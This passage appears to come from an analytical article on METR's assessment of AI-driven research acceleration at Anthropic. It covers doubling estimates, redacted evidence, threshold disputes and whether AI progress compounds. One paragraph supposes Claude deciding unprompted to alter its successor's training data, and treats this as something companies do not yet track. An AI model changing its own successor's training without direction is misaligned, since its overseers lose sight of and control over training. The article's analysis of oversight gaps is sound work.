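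When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled, but that a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes this judgement to most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

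News coverage left out some of these qualifications. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The figure measures how quickly scores rose on tasks with clear answers, and METR is unsure how closely that tracks ability in messier work.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. The 80% applies only to the increase in pace. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI contributed about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. Without AI's help the pace would have been about 1.2, so progress was roughly 1.6 times as fast with it.

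Outsiders can't check the 80%, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. METR was allowed to list what it couldn't describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the most important finding for forecasters, but the public can't check it.

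Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published benchmarks. That may be true, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers remain very uncertain about it, so publishing it might not settle the matter.

METR disclosed that one member of its team had received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed this person's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

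### Had Anthropic already crossed its threshold?

Anthropic said in its public Risk Report of August 2026 that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The private version, which METR read, was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup in that version was just below 2. The company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

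METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed what it calls Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, based on her reading of the assessment and the policy. In early November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its S-1, the document that a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public.

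The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either number. If METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is read loosely as odds, the true figure has about a two-in-five chance of being above 2. As Cotra paraphrases it, the policy applies when Anthropic observes or expects a doubling, and those odds don't clearly show whether a doubling has happened. If the policy is meant to give early warning, it would make more sense to act once there is a substantial chance that the true figure is above 2 than to wait for the central estimate to reach 2.

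The dispute also depends on how much of the doubling has to come from AI. In April, Anthropic referred to an "AI-attributable doubling". If AI has to double the pace by itself, METR's central figures are too low, since AI raised it only about 1.6-fold. The figures come very close to the threshold if the pace has to double and AI only has to be plausibly the main reason, a reading closer to Cotra's paraphrase of the July policy.

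The baseline is also debatable. Anthropic compares today's pace with the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much. METR's baseline runs to October 2025, eight months after Claude Code appeared, so it probably includes some help from AI. The rise would be larger if measured from a period without that help. But METR warns that progress during its baseline period may have been unusually slow, in which case the rise from a more typical period would be smaller.

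Cotra's reading and Anthropic's "may imminently meet" are both reasonable. The public claim of "not yet by a factor of 2" is harder to defend, because Anthropic's private estimate was so close to 2 that the company couldn't rule out having passed it.

### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra thinks doubling the overall pace of progress is more significant than it sounds, because researchers would have to speed up by much more than a factor of two. Capabilities come from better algorithms and more training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and experiments, and if the two matter equally, researchers have to speed up by the square of that factor, or roughly four to nine times.

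Cotra then adds an allowance for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so AI's help has to keep growing to hold the new pace. This brings her to about ten times today, a figure she calls very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. Cotra asks readers to imagine each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. This is worth more than a tenfold increase in staff, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

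Kwa's figure of 3.5 for a doubling differs from Cotra's mostly because Kwa's rule is about doubling the pace of research, while Cotra starts from overall capabilities, which also depend on training compute. If algorithms have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, Greenblatt's rule implies that researchers must be sped up about five to seven times, which is well within Cotra's range. She goes up to ten to allow for ideas becoming harder to find, which is the least certain part of the calculation.

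Some well-informed people had expected much less. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had predicted an overall speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. About six weeks before METR published, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

### Whether the acceleration feeds on itself

Anthropic's progress has very probably sped up, and AI is probably the main cause. This is the best evidence so far that the laboratory loop has a large effect, but much weaker evidence that the loop sustains its own acceleration.

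METR fitted a single rate to the whole period since October 2025, so its estimate doesn't show whether progress is still speeding up. The average would be 1.9 whether the pace had jumped to 1.9 and stayed there or climbed steadily from 1.4 to 2.4, but only in the second case would progress still be speeding up. The two cases are very hard to distinguish with a year of data and an interval as wide as METR's, and this will get harder because Anthropic's models are running out of room to improve on the benchmarks.

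Outside inputs were also still growing. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but compute was still increasing. Kwa estimates that it grows about threefold a year, and that this would increase the effective input to research about 1.6-fold each year even with no contribution from AI labour.

Cotra nevertheless takes compounding seriously, and writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Her argument about harder ideas gives this some support, because if the easy discoveries are running out and Anthropic has still kept up its doubled pace, AI's help must have been growing. In the METR economists' calibration, each point of capability has to add 15% to research productivity for that help to raise the pace further, and so far each has added about 9%. A tenfold gain in researchers' speed, spread over the same 16 points, would be about 15%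 a point. The true figure is probably lower, because Anthropic's later models have added more points since then and researchers' speed is only one input to research. Even so, the shortfall from 15% is much smaller than it looked in September.

But according to METR, AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life" that suggest it soon might. Anthropic reports that Claude is far behind people at choosing goals. Research at Anthropic has therefore probably not reached Cotra's parity milestone. METR's figures suggest that if Anthropic lost its AI, progress would fall from 1.9 to around 1.2 times the old rate, or perhaps lower because the easy discoveries have already been made. If it lost its people instead, the most important parts of training would probably nearly stop.

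Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the trend will also hold for the decisions AI is currently worst at making, so the dates are probably earlier than a central estimate.

Nobody has measured adaptivity. Anthropic counts who wrote the code, but the count would be the same whether an engineer asked Claude for a better data filter or Claude decided unprompted to change its successor's data. To tell these cases apart, companies would have to record who first proposed each change to a training run and how many of the AI's own proposals they kept.

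### The data people want

The most useful missing information is probably what Anthropic redacted. Estimates of algorithmic progress would help show how fast research is getting harder, and details of bottlenecks would show what might stop the acceleration. Anthropic's worry that competitors would benefit is serious, because publishing a method for faster progress could speed everyone up. But this doesn't apply to sharing the information with a regulator sworn to secrecy. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to read the whole assessment, and endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

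METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. Anthropic withdrew from that part midway, before METR reached a conclusion. This split would matter even if the estimate of 1.9 were wrong, because safety research falls behind if it speeds up less than other research.

Other requests would be easier for companies to meet. After the February survey, METR asked Anthropic to survey more people, offer more finely graded answer choices, and report measures that change before research speeds up. Kwa wants code counts adjusted for quality and length, along with records of how researchers divide their time. A large drop in the share of the day spent coding would suggest that other work has become the bottleneck.

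METR's economists want the experiment described earlier, in which research teams get random amounts of labour and computing power. Companies could add a cheaper one by withholding the newest model from randomly chosen teams for a few weeks after its internal release. Researchers who refuse to give up AI might agree to use the previous model. If each new model sped up the teams using it by more than the previous model had, the company would have some direct evidence that its gains were compounding.
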